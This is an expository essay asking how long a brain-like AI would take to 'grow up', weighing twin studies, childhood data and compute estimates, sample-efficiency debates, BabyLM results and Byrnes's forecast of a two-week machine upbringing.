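Hunting takes knowledge as well as strength. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, an average hunt lasts nearly nine hours and covers more than 11 miles, and about a third of hunters come home without meat, according to ASU News' *Measuring a lifespan of learning* (2020). The article also cites earlier research in which hunting returns peaked almost 20 years after physical strength, which would make know-how the main reason for the late peak. The larger study by Koster and colleagues is less clear. They note that strength and knowledge of the local environment both level off at around the age when the average hunter peaks, and most of their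 data sets recorded only the hunters' ages.

*Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* also points out that only 7 percent of the hunting records came from people under 20 and 0.2 percent from children under ten, so the early part of the curve depends heavily on the statistical model. But *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* describes a separate study in which Tsimane' people had acquired most of their skills, including producing food, by age 20.

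So it takes most of two decades to become a competent adult, even where people live partly by hunting. A machine could skip the part of that time spent growing a body big enough to do the work.

### Twins, adoption and the family home

Behavior geneticists have concluded that genes explain most of the differences in IQ between people, and that the family home explains surprisingly little. This seems to contradict much of the above.

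*Heritability* is the share of the differences in a trait, within a particular population at a particular time, that goes with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have virtually the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. In the simplest version,

r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = ½h² + c²

where

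- **r** is the correlation between the twins' scores, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated;
- **h²** is heritability;
- **c²** is the share of the differences that comes from whatever twins in the same home have in common, such as their parents' income and the books on the shelves.

Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives h². If identical twins' scores correlated at 0.86 and fraternal twins' at 0.48, h² would be 2 × (0.86 − 0.48) = 0.76, and c² would be 0.86 − 0.76 = 0.10. The remaining 0.14 would come from experiences the twins didn't share and from errors in the test.

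Bouchard (2013), in *The Wilson effect*, reviewed twin and adoption studies and put the heritability of IQ at about 0.80 by the age of 18 to 20, and the effect of the shared home at about 0.10. The home matters more in early childhood. *The Heritability of Cognitive Ability Across the Lifespan*, which covers 116 twin studies, finds no sign that the shared home explains any of the differences between adults. In adoption studies, the IQs of unrelated children who grow up together are somewhat similar in childhood but hardly similar in adulthood.

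Critics say the simple equations overestimate the genetic share, because parents pass on habits and knowledge as well as DNA. Feldman and Ramachandran (2018), in *Missing compared to what?*, argue that adding cultural inheritance to the models can sharply reduce that share. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* reports that doing so lowers the heritability of IQ from 0.5–0.8 to 0.29–0.42, though the estimate depends on how the modelers represent cultural transmission. Part of the genetic share also works through learning, because keen learners seek out more to learn. But even a heritability of 0.80 would not much weaken the case for schooling.

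### A school that explains none of the differences

In a hypothetical town, there are three equally common kinds of children, who differ only in their genes. Without school, they would score 40, 50 and 60 on a test of reading and arithmetic. Twelve years of school add 30 points to any child's score, and every child gets all twelve, so the scores are 70, 80 and 90.

Statisticians measure differences by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For these scores it is (10² + 0² + 10²)/3, or about 67. All of it comes from genes, so heritability is 100 percent and schooling explains none of the differences. If the town closed its schools, everyone in the next generation would score 30 points lower, at 40, 50 and 60, but heritability would still be 100 percent. IQ scores would also stay the same once testers had reset the average to 100.

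Now suppose that half of each group goes to school and half doesn't. Schooling adds a variance of 15², or 225, because each child now scores 15 points above or below what they would with an average amount of school. The total variance is about 292, so heritability falls to 67/292, or 23 percent, even though the children's genes and the effect of a year of school haven't changed.

Height is highly heritable, yet the average height of Japanese people rose by three or four inches in about thirty years after the Second World War. *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) describes this rise and cites the wide variation in nutrition just after the war. Similarly, in the Flynn effect, scores rose by far more than the differences between ordinary homes would predict.

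Identical twins who grew up apart are the closest real case to the town where only half the children go to school. *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart* (Horvath and Fabricant, 2025) covers all 87 published pairs with individual scores and biographies. Twins with similar schooling differed by an average of 5.8 IQ points, those with somewhat different schooling by 12.1, and those with very different schooling by 15.1. According to Beautiful Minds' *Schooling impacts IQ*, identical twins who grow up together differ by about 6 points and strangers by about 17. Only ten pairs had very different schooling, and their homes probably differed in other ways too. Still, this pattern would be expected if earlier twin studies found small environmental effects partly because most twins had similar schooling.

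### What the twin studies do establish

Within the normal range of homes, extra effort by parents does little to change a child's adult IQ. If the environment siblings share accounts for 10 percent of the variance, the standard deviation of its effect is √0.10 × 15, or about 4.7 points. A home better than five-sixths of the others would then raise a child's adult score by about that much more than an average home would, including the effects of money, neighborhood and choice of school. Educational toys alone would presumably do much less.

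This finding is about IQ, not everything parents pass on. Piano lessons, for example, teach children to play the piano. Bouchard also limits his conclusions to Western industrial democracies, where most of the studies took place. Nearly all the children in those studies had adequate food, a family that talked to them and years of school, unlike the children in the Romanian institutions.

If ordinary homes produce much the same results as excellent ones, the designers of a brain-like AI might not need to find the best possible upbringing, and could gain more by adjusting the learning algorithm. But ordinary homes draw on a very long history of people raising children, and the first attempt to bring up a machine could easily fall outside the range of upbringings that the twin studies cover.

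## How much data and computation a childhood contains

Twenty years of ordinary upbringing provides very little input by the standards of AI. Developers train LLMs on tens of thousands of times more language than a child encounters. The brain may also perform no more computation in those years than a large company could have paid for in 2019. The brain's learning algorithm may be far better than any machine's, or these comparisons may leave out most of what a child learns from.

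### Twenty years in operations and words

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has by the age of 20 been awake for

20 × 365 × 16 ≈ 117,000 hours, or about 4.2 × 10⁸ seconds

Researchers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to do tasks as well as a brain does. At that rate, a childhood comes to

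4.2 × 10⁸ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about four times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million words over 117,000 hours. He puts the training data of the most capable LLMs at tens to hundreds of trillions of *tokens*, which are words and pieces of words. If a token counts as a word, ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much language as a childhood contains, and 200 trillion is a million times as much.

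The estimate of computation depends mostly on the brain's speed, since counting sleep as well as waking hours would add only half. *Biological Anchors*, a blog post by the writer Scott Alexander, gives Carlsmith's range as 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so a childhood could take from 4 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The word count is less uncertain. Frank (2026) says in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that young children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. Patel's rate works out at about a million a month, which is high for a small child, and a lower rate would widen the gap with LLMs further.

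### Cotra's lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in her draft report on AI timelines and called it the *lifetime anchor*. She counted every second of 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computation would have cost about $10 million in 2019. She then multiplied the amount of computation by a factor centered on 1,000, because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains. She gave the result only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast.

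One of her reasons was that no company had yet trained a transformative AI, the objection Byrnes later answered. The other was that, to become that capable with so little computation, the neural networks people were building would have to be smaller than she thought likely, which would mean engineers had designed something much more efficient than the brain. They would also have to learn from tasks that took only 1 to 10 seconds each, but she thought the most important abilities would probably need much longer tasks. A manager, for instance, may wait months to find out whether a plan worked.

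She chose her factor of 1,000 partly because many neural networks already needed far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Steven Byrnes replies that an algorithm like the brain's should need only about as much data as a brain does. He also thinks Carlsmith's figure already includes the cost of doing a brain's work on computer chips, so an extra penalty would count the same inefficiency twice. He guesses that the factor would be well below one once engineers have had a few years to improve the software.

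Cotra estimated when the methods of the day would produce transformative AI, while Byrnes estimated what training would cost with an algorithm that nobody has yet. Alexander later wrote, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that Cotra's central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. But the progress since her estimate has come from models that train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it doesn't show that the lifetime anchor was right.

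### The learner driver

*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, argues that it is unfair to compare the few dozen hours a teenager can take to learn to drive with the years of data self-driving systems need. The comparison makes the teenager look far superior in *sample efficiency*, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. But before the first lesson, the teenager has spent most of two decades learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and what road signs mean. AI developers would call the lessons *fine-tuning*, a small amount of extra training for a network that has already learned a great deal.

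Even counting those years, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data than a teenager has received in their whole life. The mileage figures in the LessWrong post allow a rough check. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours. This is 11 million times as long as 30 hours of lessons, but only about 3,600 times as long as the 93,000 hours that a 16-year-old has been awake. Counting the upbringing therefore shrinks the gap by a factor of about 3,000.

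Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver. That driving took only about 70 times as many hours as the teenager has been awake, although the company also trains on billions of simulated miles. These figures are crude, because the companies don't learn something new from every mile and a teenager learns little about driving from most hours of childhood.

The LessWrong post attributes much of the remaining gap to the size of the car's computer. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same skill. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. A human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections that play a similar role, though nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to.

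### A game without familiar objects

The best evidence that earlier learning helps comes from a video game experiment in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018). The researchers designed a game in which a small figure has to climb ladders, avoid spikes and enemies, fetch a key and reach a door. They did not tell players the goal. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing how it worked, and recruited 120 people online for each version.

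| Version | Average minutes to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Objects such as the key, spikes and door drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space filled with patterns that look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| The same patterns, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks, with many decoy blocks among them | 7.7 |
| All of these cues hidden at once | 20 |

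In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 times in the original, and moved almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorizing the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Another version replaced the ladders with fire and the spikes with ice creams. Players took 6.1 minutes to finish it, longer than when the objects were plain blocks, so they were relying on what they already knew.

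Most of that knowledge probably didn't come from teaching. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies have a basic notion of an object by about two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but don't recognize individual objects quickly until about 18 to 24 months. Removing the cues that babies can use earliest hurt players most. People have to learn from their culture what keys and ladders are for, but hiding what the objects were did less harm than hiding which things were objects at all. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the genome and a person's own early experience than about what other people pass on.

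It also leaves much of the gap between people and machines unexplained. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and a learning program driven by curiosity needed about 4 million. After the researchers redrew that game without familiar objects, people needed 6,500 and the program still needed about 4 million, so the human advantage fell from about 1,300 times to about 600 times. The players still knew that things fall and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, the researchers themselves struggled to finish the game, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

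Newer programs learn much faster. According to the LessWrong post, EfficientZero V2 (2024) gets about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games and beats the human score on 15 of them. It learns a model of each game, uses the model to plan, and replays old experience to learn more from it. It does badly in games that require long exploration before any reward. In the detective game Private Eye, it scored about 100, compared with a human score of about 70,000. Byrnes objects to treating two hours as the program's whole experience, because its replay is in addition to those two hours. A person who replays a chess game in his head isn't paying attention to anything else, so human replay takes up time that could have gone to new input.

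### Whether the senses fill the gap

A child also sees, hears and touches things. The LessWrong post estimates, from recordings of guinea pigs' eyes, that the two optic nerves together carry about 12 million bits of distinct information a second. By the age of 12, that adds up to about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Over the 4.2 × 10⁸ waking seconds of a twenty-year childhood, it adds up to about 30 times the information in that text, so by this estimate the child gets more data than the LLM.

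Patel's estimate is thousands of times lower. He thinks everything the senses deliver by adulthood is worth tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than an LLM's training data. The estimates differ mainly in how they count repetition. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern calls the raw rate "meaningless" because most sensory input is so predictable, like the view of someone sitting in a room staring at a screen. The LessWrong post acknowledges that it hasn't subtracted repetition over longer periods, which probably accounts for most of the repetition.

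Byrnes, Patel and Gwern cite blind and deaf people to argue that the amount of sensory data matters little. Byrnes thinks more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual, though he says he hasn't checked the figure. If he is right, people blind from birth, who are just as intelligent as everyone else, get less than a hundredth of the usual amount. But the LessWrong post contains a guess that the other senses together supply about as much data as vision. In that case blindness would only halve the input, and the argument would depend on the much smaller number of people who are both deaf and blind.

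Patel also claims that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words. This is doubtful, because a deaf child in a signing family can take in plenty of language by eye.

The argument works well against the idea that people are intelligent because their senses supply so much data, but it doesn't show that they could do without other people. Blind and deaf people who do well have nearly always had a language and someone to use it with. The Nicaraguan home signers had good eyesight and had watched people count all their lives, but they couldn't reliably match sets of more than three objects. Learning and practicing a few dozen number words would have helped them more than another petabyte of visual data.

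### What evolution and a large brain could contribute

Another reply is that evolution has already done the training, so a newborn doesn't start from nothing. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while the largest LLMs take up terabytes. The genome actually holds only about 750 megabytes, because each of its three billion letters has just four possibilities. Only 1 or 2 percent of it codes for proteins, and even the whole genome is too small to store billions of learned connection strengths.

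Evolution could have produced good instructions for learning. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, suggests that much of the brain's evolution went into its *loss functions*, the measures of error that a learner tries to reduce. LLMs mostly start with a simple one, predicting the next token. The brain might have many, which switch on in different regions at different ages, giving each region its own curriculum. If so, part of what looks like a well-planned upbringing is already in the genome. The LessWrong post also says that innate rewards such as curiosity probably help, but warns that engineers may need a lot of computation to rediscover the more specialized ones.

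The brain's size might help too, because larger networks learn more from each example. Patel argues that this can't be enough, using a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where

- **loss** is how badly the model predicts text;
- **N** is the number of parameters and **D** the number of training tokens;
- **E** is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable;
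- **A**, **B**, **α** and **β** are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28.

If a developer splits a fixed amount of computation between model size and data to minimize loss, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The size term, A/N^α, is then 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the data term, B/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of about 8.5, which is 1.82^(1/0.28).

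Patel rounds this to ten, and both figures are far smaller than 50,000. The saving would be larger for a model that started out too small for its data, so size could still matter a great deal for a model that runs in a car. The formula covers only one kind of network, within the range researchers have tested, so we can't use it to predict how a brain-sized network of another kind would learn. Still, the formula makes it unlikely that a bigger LLM trained in the usual way would learn as efficiently as a child.

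### Learning a new skill after training

Patel says that AI models, even after a general education, don't pick up new skills as quickly as an educated person. If upbringing explained the whole human advantage, they should. For each skill, he writes, AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes, even for something as ordinary as polishing a Word document. Someone who can already program doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. A model in training may also make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

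The LessWrong post gives a good counterexample. An LLM can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, and can work with new software after reading the manual once, much as an educated adult can. But this learning lasts only for a single conversation and doesn't change the model's parameters. Patel is describing the training that does change them, and that training still takes far more practice than a person needs.

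In his reply, Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair. But he says no existing general-purpose learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. Anyone who had one, he argues, would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla did.

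The LessWrong author replied that the resulting network might be too big for a car, and gave a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The author also accepted that a few ideas are still missing. Learning from two years of driving would be impressive, but that is much more than 30 hours. Byrnes has the stronger argument on present evidence, though he can't be certain that today's methods would fail, because nobody has tried giving a very large network 18 years of varied experience.

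### Language models with a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. This limit makes the comparison with children much fairer, at least for language. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

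The models do fairly well on grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, reviewed results on a test that pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The best model scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual adults score just under 90 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. Studies cited in the review suggest that by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

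The models did much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists find most interesting, and did barely better than chance on how to form questions. Most were also trained on the same text three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. Wilcox et al. (2025) are more positive, and conclude from the first round that a model can learn robust facts about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in the way a person plausibly would.

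Knowledge of the world is harder to learn than grammar from so few words. Feng, Tan and Frank (*Baby Scale*, 2026) trained models on transcripts of what children in 20 families said and heard at home, about 2.8 million tokens. The best model scored 67 percent on grammar, but none did better than guessing on a test of everyday knowledge, such as what is likely to happen in a given situation. Unlike the children, the models could not see what people were talking about.

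Attempts to imitate other features of an upbringing have helped little. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many teams gave their models easier material first, but the best results came from changing the network or what it was trained to predict. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) mentions one team in the first round that gained significantly from ordering its material. In the third round, models that got feedback from a larger teacher model generally did worse than those trained on text alone. Bazin and colleagues also found that one kind of model scored the same after training on conversations with children as after training on the same amount of Wikipedia. These experiments imitate parents and teachers only crudely, but they suggest that better teaching won't make today's networks learn like children.

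Charpentier and colleagues also found that models trained on 100 million words couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 childhoods' worth of language at Patel's rate. The LessWrong post cites this ability to learn quickly from a prompt as evidence that trained networks can be as efficient as people. They can, but they need far more language than a person does to become that efficient.

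### How children speed up

Frank's study suggests how children might get by on so little. He used parents' reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and fitted a model in which the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

age^κ

The exponent κ describes how steeply a child's odds of saying a word rise with age. If κ were 1, every hour of listening would count equally, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. For example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day. When Frank trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the equivalent figure stayed around 1.

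He offers two explanations. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and they learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. His data can't separate these two effects, and κ also includes improvements in children's ability to speak. If learning to learn is the main cause, people acquire part of their sample efficiency in their early years, and a newly built brain-like AI would start as slow as a baby. But the language models were trained on much the same kind of speech and didn't speed up, so experience speeds up learning only in a learner that can use it.

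### What upbringing explains

Upbringing explains much of why adults learn new skills so quickly. In the driving example, it accounts for a factor of about 3,000, and probably less, since much of childhood is irrelevant to driving. It can't explain how a child learns so much from so few words, because a baby has no earlier upbringing to draw on. That part of the advantage has to come mostly from the learning algorithm, the brain's size and growth, and whatever drives and loss functions evolution supplied.

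If a brain-like AI learned as a brain does, a few hundred million words and some experience of the world would probably be enough to train it, and the computation would be affordable across most of Carlsmith's range. Developers could still choose the wrong words and experiences, but the amount of data needed is a weak reason to expect a long delay. The twenty years would matter more if the machine had to learn at a child's pace.

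## How quickly a brain-like learner could be brought up

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes forecasts that a machine would learn faster than a child, going from a random start to adult level in perhaps a couple of weeks. This depends partly on the hardware. He thinks a single consumer graphics card might take many months, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are widely available Nvidia chips.

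Byrnes assumes in his forecast that the machine would learn at least 100 times as fast as a person. He expects this speed to come from faster hardware, many copies learning at the same time, and cutting out the time people spend on things other than learning. He doesn't say how much each would contribute.

### The arithmetic of two weeks

A 100-fold speed-up turns 20 years into about ten weeks:

20 years ÷ 100 = 0.2 years ≈ 10.4 weeks

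Twenty years is about 1,040 weeks, so the machine would have to learn about 520 times as fast as a person to finish in two weeks. Byrnes wrote "100+", which allows for this, but a two-week upbringing needs about five times the minimum speed he gives.

Some of that extra speed would come from not sleeping. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, and a machine that runs around the clock gets 336 hours in two weeks, so it would need to learn only about 350 times as fast as a waking person. Byrnes also points out in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, even though they haven't spent every minute learning. Using fifteen years of 16-hour days would lower the figure to about 260, or to 130 if half of those hours taught nothing useful.

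It is hard to know which hours of a human upbringing a machine could skip. The brain seems to use sleep to strengthen what it learned during the day, so a brain-like algorithm might need time for something similar. Byrnes would like an AI that cares more about ideas than about status and gossip, but people also learn whom to trust through gossip.

### Faster chips

Byrnes estimates that computer chips are about ten million times faster than neurons. The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using billions of them at once, and programmers would have to spread the same work over a much smaller number of fast processors. Even if they did this 100,000 times less effectively than the brain does, he argues, the machine would still run 100 times faster.

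The main obstacle is probably traffic between chips. A 2015 comparison by the research group AI Impacts implied that the best supercomputers couldn't pass signals quickly enough to simulate a brain even at normal speed. Byrnes replied that the comparison assumed nearly every signal had to travel between chips. If 400 chips shared the work, each would handle a cube of brain about 13.5 millimeters wide, and most connections between neurons are shorter than that. He estimated that traffic between chips would be roughly a thousand times lower than the comparison implied. He isn't a specialist in this kind of computing, and he warned that two ways of counting the nerve fibers differed by a factor of about 17.

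AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained in 14 days using about 10²³ FLOP, is a more practical benchmark. At that rate, the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra estimates a brain performs in 30 years would take 140 days, about 80 times faster than real life. This assumes that programmers could split a brain-like algorithm across many chips as easily as they split AlphaStar.

The forecast of ten chips is more doubtful than the forecast of two weeks. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a forum post that argues against a sudden leap in AI, puts a high-end chip at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In two weeks, ten of them could perform at most

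10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 1.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

Byrnes expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that LLMs needed in 2022. His reference is GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a brain-like AI would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten chips could do that in 23 days at full speed, though chips rarely sustain full speed. His numbers are therefore roughly consistent. But at Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed, a childhood takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, 35 times what ten chips could do in two weeks. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that human-level training would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, or 80 to 8,000 times that two-week total.

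These differences affect who could raise such a machine more than how long it would take. At Carlsmith's central estimate, about 350 chips could complete the training in two weeks. One commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post put the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at roughly $200,000, which many companies could pay. If the training took 10²⁶ FLOP, finishing in two weeks would require more than 80,000 chips, which only a few companies could supply.

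Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. According to the same forum post, the brain stores about 10 terabytes and uses its synapses about 10¹⁴ times a second. A high-end chip holds about 100 gigabytes and can fetch about 10¹² stored values a second. Ten chips would have a tenth of the brain's storage. If they had to fetch a value for every use of a synapse, they would also learn ten times more slowly than a child. Byrnes would probably answer that a well-designed program needs to store and fetch much less than a brain does. Engineers can also fetch a value once and use it for many copies of the learner, but this works only if the copies can share what they learn.

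### Many copies learning at once

In the comments on his 2021 post, Byrnes imagined programmers making ten copies of a model equivalent to an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a baking show, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. The programmers then try to combine what the copies learned into one model that is as good as if it had done all ten things in turn.

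Engineers already do something like splitting and merging a learner when they train today's neural networks, by averaging the changes computed from many different examples. Byrnes didn't think this settled whether a brain-like learner could do the same, because the brain may learn in a very different way. A commenter replied that animals have no way to split and merge, so the fact that they don't isn't evidence that their learning algorithm wouldn't allow it. The commenter also cited Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who trained an image-recognition network in 3,000 large steps, where the usual method took 117,000 small ones. With enough chips, this could make training 39 times faster, because only the steps have to happen one after another. However, each large step uses all the training examples, so total computation goes up.

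Byrnes was cautiously optimistic that merging could work for unrelated subjects if programmers did it often enough. He thought it wouldn't work for subjects that build on each other, since people learn multiplication before exponents for good reason. He didn't know whether parallel experience would cut 30 years to 15, five or two. His 2025 forecast refers back to this discussion without giving a new figure, so the speed-up from parallel experience is still a guess.

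### Someone has to build the environment

A fast learner still needs something to learn from. This was the main point of the reader who doubted that a program could quickly invent a language. Byrnes had argued that neuroscientists' theories of the cortex must be incomplete, because simulations based on a complete theory could do everything people do. The reader answered that even a correct simulation might be unable to do so, because a human brain is also useless without 5 to 15 years of training, in which adults step in at the right stages.

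Byrnes replied that the existing models are so crude that no upbringing would help them. He also thought a suitable environment would be much easier to provide than the reader supposed. Some children are so keen to learn that nobody has to make them study. With a library or the internet, they teach themselves mathematics or programming to an expert level, and they can email an expert if they get stuck.

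The reader accepted this but pointed out that such children have already learned to talk, and much else, by imitating adults. They also live among books and tools other people made. The reader knew of several brilliant people with little conventional schooling, but none who had been feral children.

Byrnes then changed his post from saying that simulations based on a correct theory *would* do everything the cortex does to saying that people *could* use such a theory to build simulations that do. He agreed that a programmer would have to create the environment, but guessed that a minimal one would be enough to make the AI capable, though he didn't mean it would be enough to make the AI safe. This environment would combine existing simulations, in which the AI could move around and stack blocks, with two-way access to the internet, especially YouTube.

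Byrnes's correction shows that the reader was right about the logic. Byrnes may still be right that the environment is easy to build, but self-taught children are weak evidence for it. They show that a learner who can already read and ask questions needs little supervision, but not how a learner would reach that point from YouTube.

Babies don't learn easily from recordings. The psychologist Patricia Kuhl and her colleagues reported in 2003 that nine-month-old American babies learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after 12 sessions with a live speaker, but not after watching the same material on video. A program might do better, since its designers can make it pay attention to a screen. But if it had a baby's drives as well as a baby's way of learning, it might have the same trouble.

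The environment Byrnes describes is also full of human culture, and two-way internet access would let the AI talk to people. Under his proposal, the AI would still get the content of an upbringing, but faster than any parent could convey it by talking.

### Experience that won't speed up

Part of an upbringing might have to happen at normal speed, however fast the chips are. The total time would then be

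T = 20 years × (s + (1 − s)/k)

where

- **T** is how long the upbringing takes;
- **s** is the share of it that has to happen at normal speed;
- **k** is how many times faster the rest goes.

The table shows how many weeks this comes to.

| Share at normal speed | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 520 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 percent | 21 | 12 | 10 |
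| 5 percent | 62 | 54 | 52 |
| 10 percent | 114 | 106 | 104 |

If even 1 percent of the upbringing couldn't be sped up, it would take more than two weeks, and if 5 percent couldn't, it would take more than a year. Faster chips would hardly help by then, because almost all of the time would go on the part they can't speed up.

Lessons that have to come in order don't necessarily belong in that share. Copies can't divide them up, but a learner on a faster chip still finishes them sooner. For example, a pupil who spends 150 hours a year on mathematics for 12 years has 1,800 hours of lessons, most of which build on earlier ones. A single machine running ten times as fast as a person would finish them in 180 hours, or about a week.

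Real people are a bigger problem because they talk and think at their own speed. If a machine ran 100 times faster than a person, a one-minute wait for an answer would be like a 100-minute wait for a person. Its designers could pause it while it waited, or have copies of it talk to many people at once. If it needed 10,000 hours of conversation, a thousand people could provide ten hours each, as long as the copies could pool what they learned. This wouldn't work for lessons that depend on one long relationship, such as finding out over several months that a friend keeps promises. An LLM could play the friend at high speed, but the machine would then learn how LLMs imitate friends.

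A machine can learn about some physical processes faster than they happen. Programmers can speed up a simulation of falling blocks, and a machine can watch a recording of a growing plant in seconds. But it can't find out from a recording what would have happened if it had watered the plant less. For that it needs either a good simulation or a real plant, which takes all summer to grow. Growing a thousand plants at once would provide more information but take just as long. How much this slows a machine's upbringing depends on whether it needs such experiments to become generally competent or can do them afterward. Most adults have never run a season-long experiment, which suggests that the machine could leave them until later.

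Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) presents the opposite view. Its characters raise software creatures called digients, who live in a virtual world and learn much as children do. After many years, one owner concludes that creating the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible".

A story can't show that this is true, and the argument depends on confusing two kinds of compression, shortening data and processing it faster. A faster machine can process data in less time even if nobody can shorten it. If digients needed every hour of their twenty years, their owners could in principle run the whole virtual world faster. But the owners couldn't speed themselves up, and the digients grow up mostly by spending time with them. The story is therefore more convincing about relationships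 with people than about experience in general.

Byrnes's two-week forecast requires real-time experience to be a very small part of the upbringing. Two weeks is 336 hours, less time than a baby spends with other people in its first two months. A machine that needed more than 336 hours with people would take longer than two weeks on any hardware, unless copies of it could share those hours.

### Failed upbringings and inefficient first versions

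The forecast is for one training run that works, but Turing expected the first child machines to be poor ones. If researchers needed twenty upbringings in a row, each at 100 times human speed, they would need about four years:

20 × 0.2 years = 4 years

Twenty upbringings would take 40 weeks at two weeks each, but four centuries at human speed, so the speed-up matters even more for trial and error than for a single upbringing.

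Twenty is only an illustration, but not an absurd one. One commenter on the 2025 post suggested that the brain's algorithm might combine something like 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution could only build on changes that helped right away, so each innovation should have been useful before the next arrived. If researchers have to find them one at a time, and can judge each only by raising a machine with it, they might well need a series of long runs. Another commenter compared this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed it from simpler engines that worked, but a copy may do nothing until the last piece is in place. If the same is true of a brain-like learner, the early upbringings would fail without showing why.

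Researchers could shorten the series by stopping a run as soon as it went wrong, or by repairing a half-trained model and carrying on, which Byrnes thinks would often be possible. They could also run several upbringings at once, though they could not then use the lessons of one to improve another. Byrnes suggests they would have a strong reason to improve the speed first if a few months of engineering could make a year-long run much faster.

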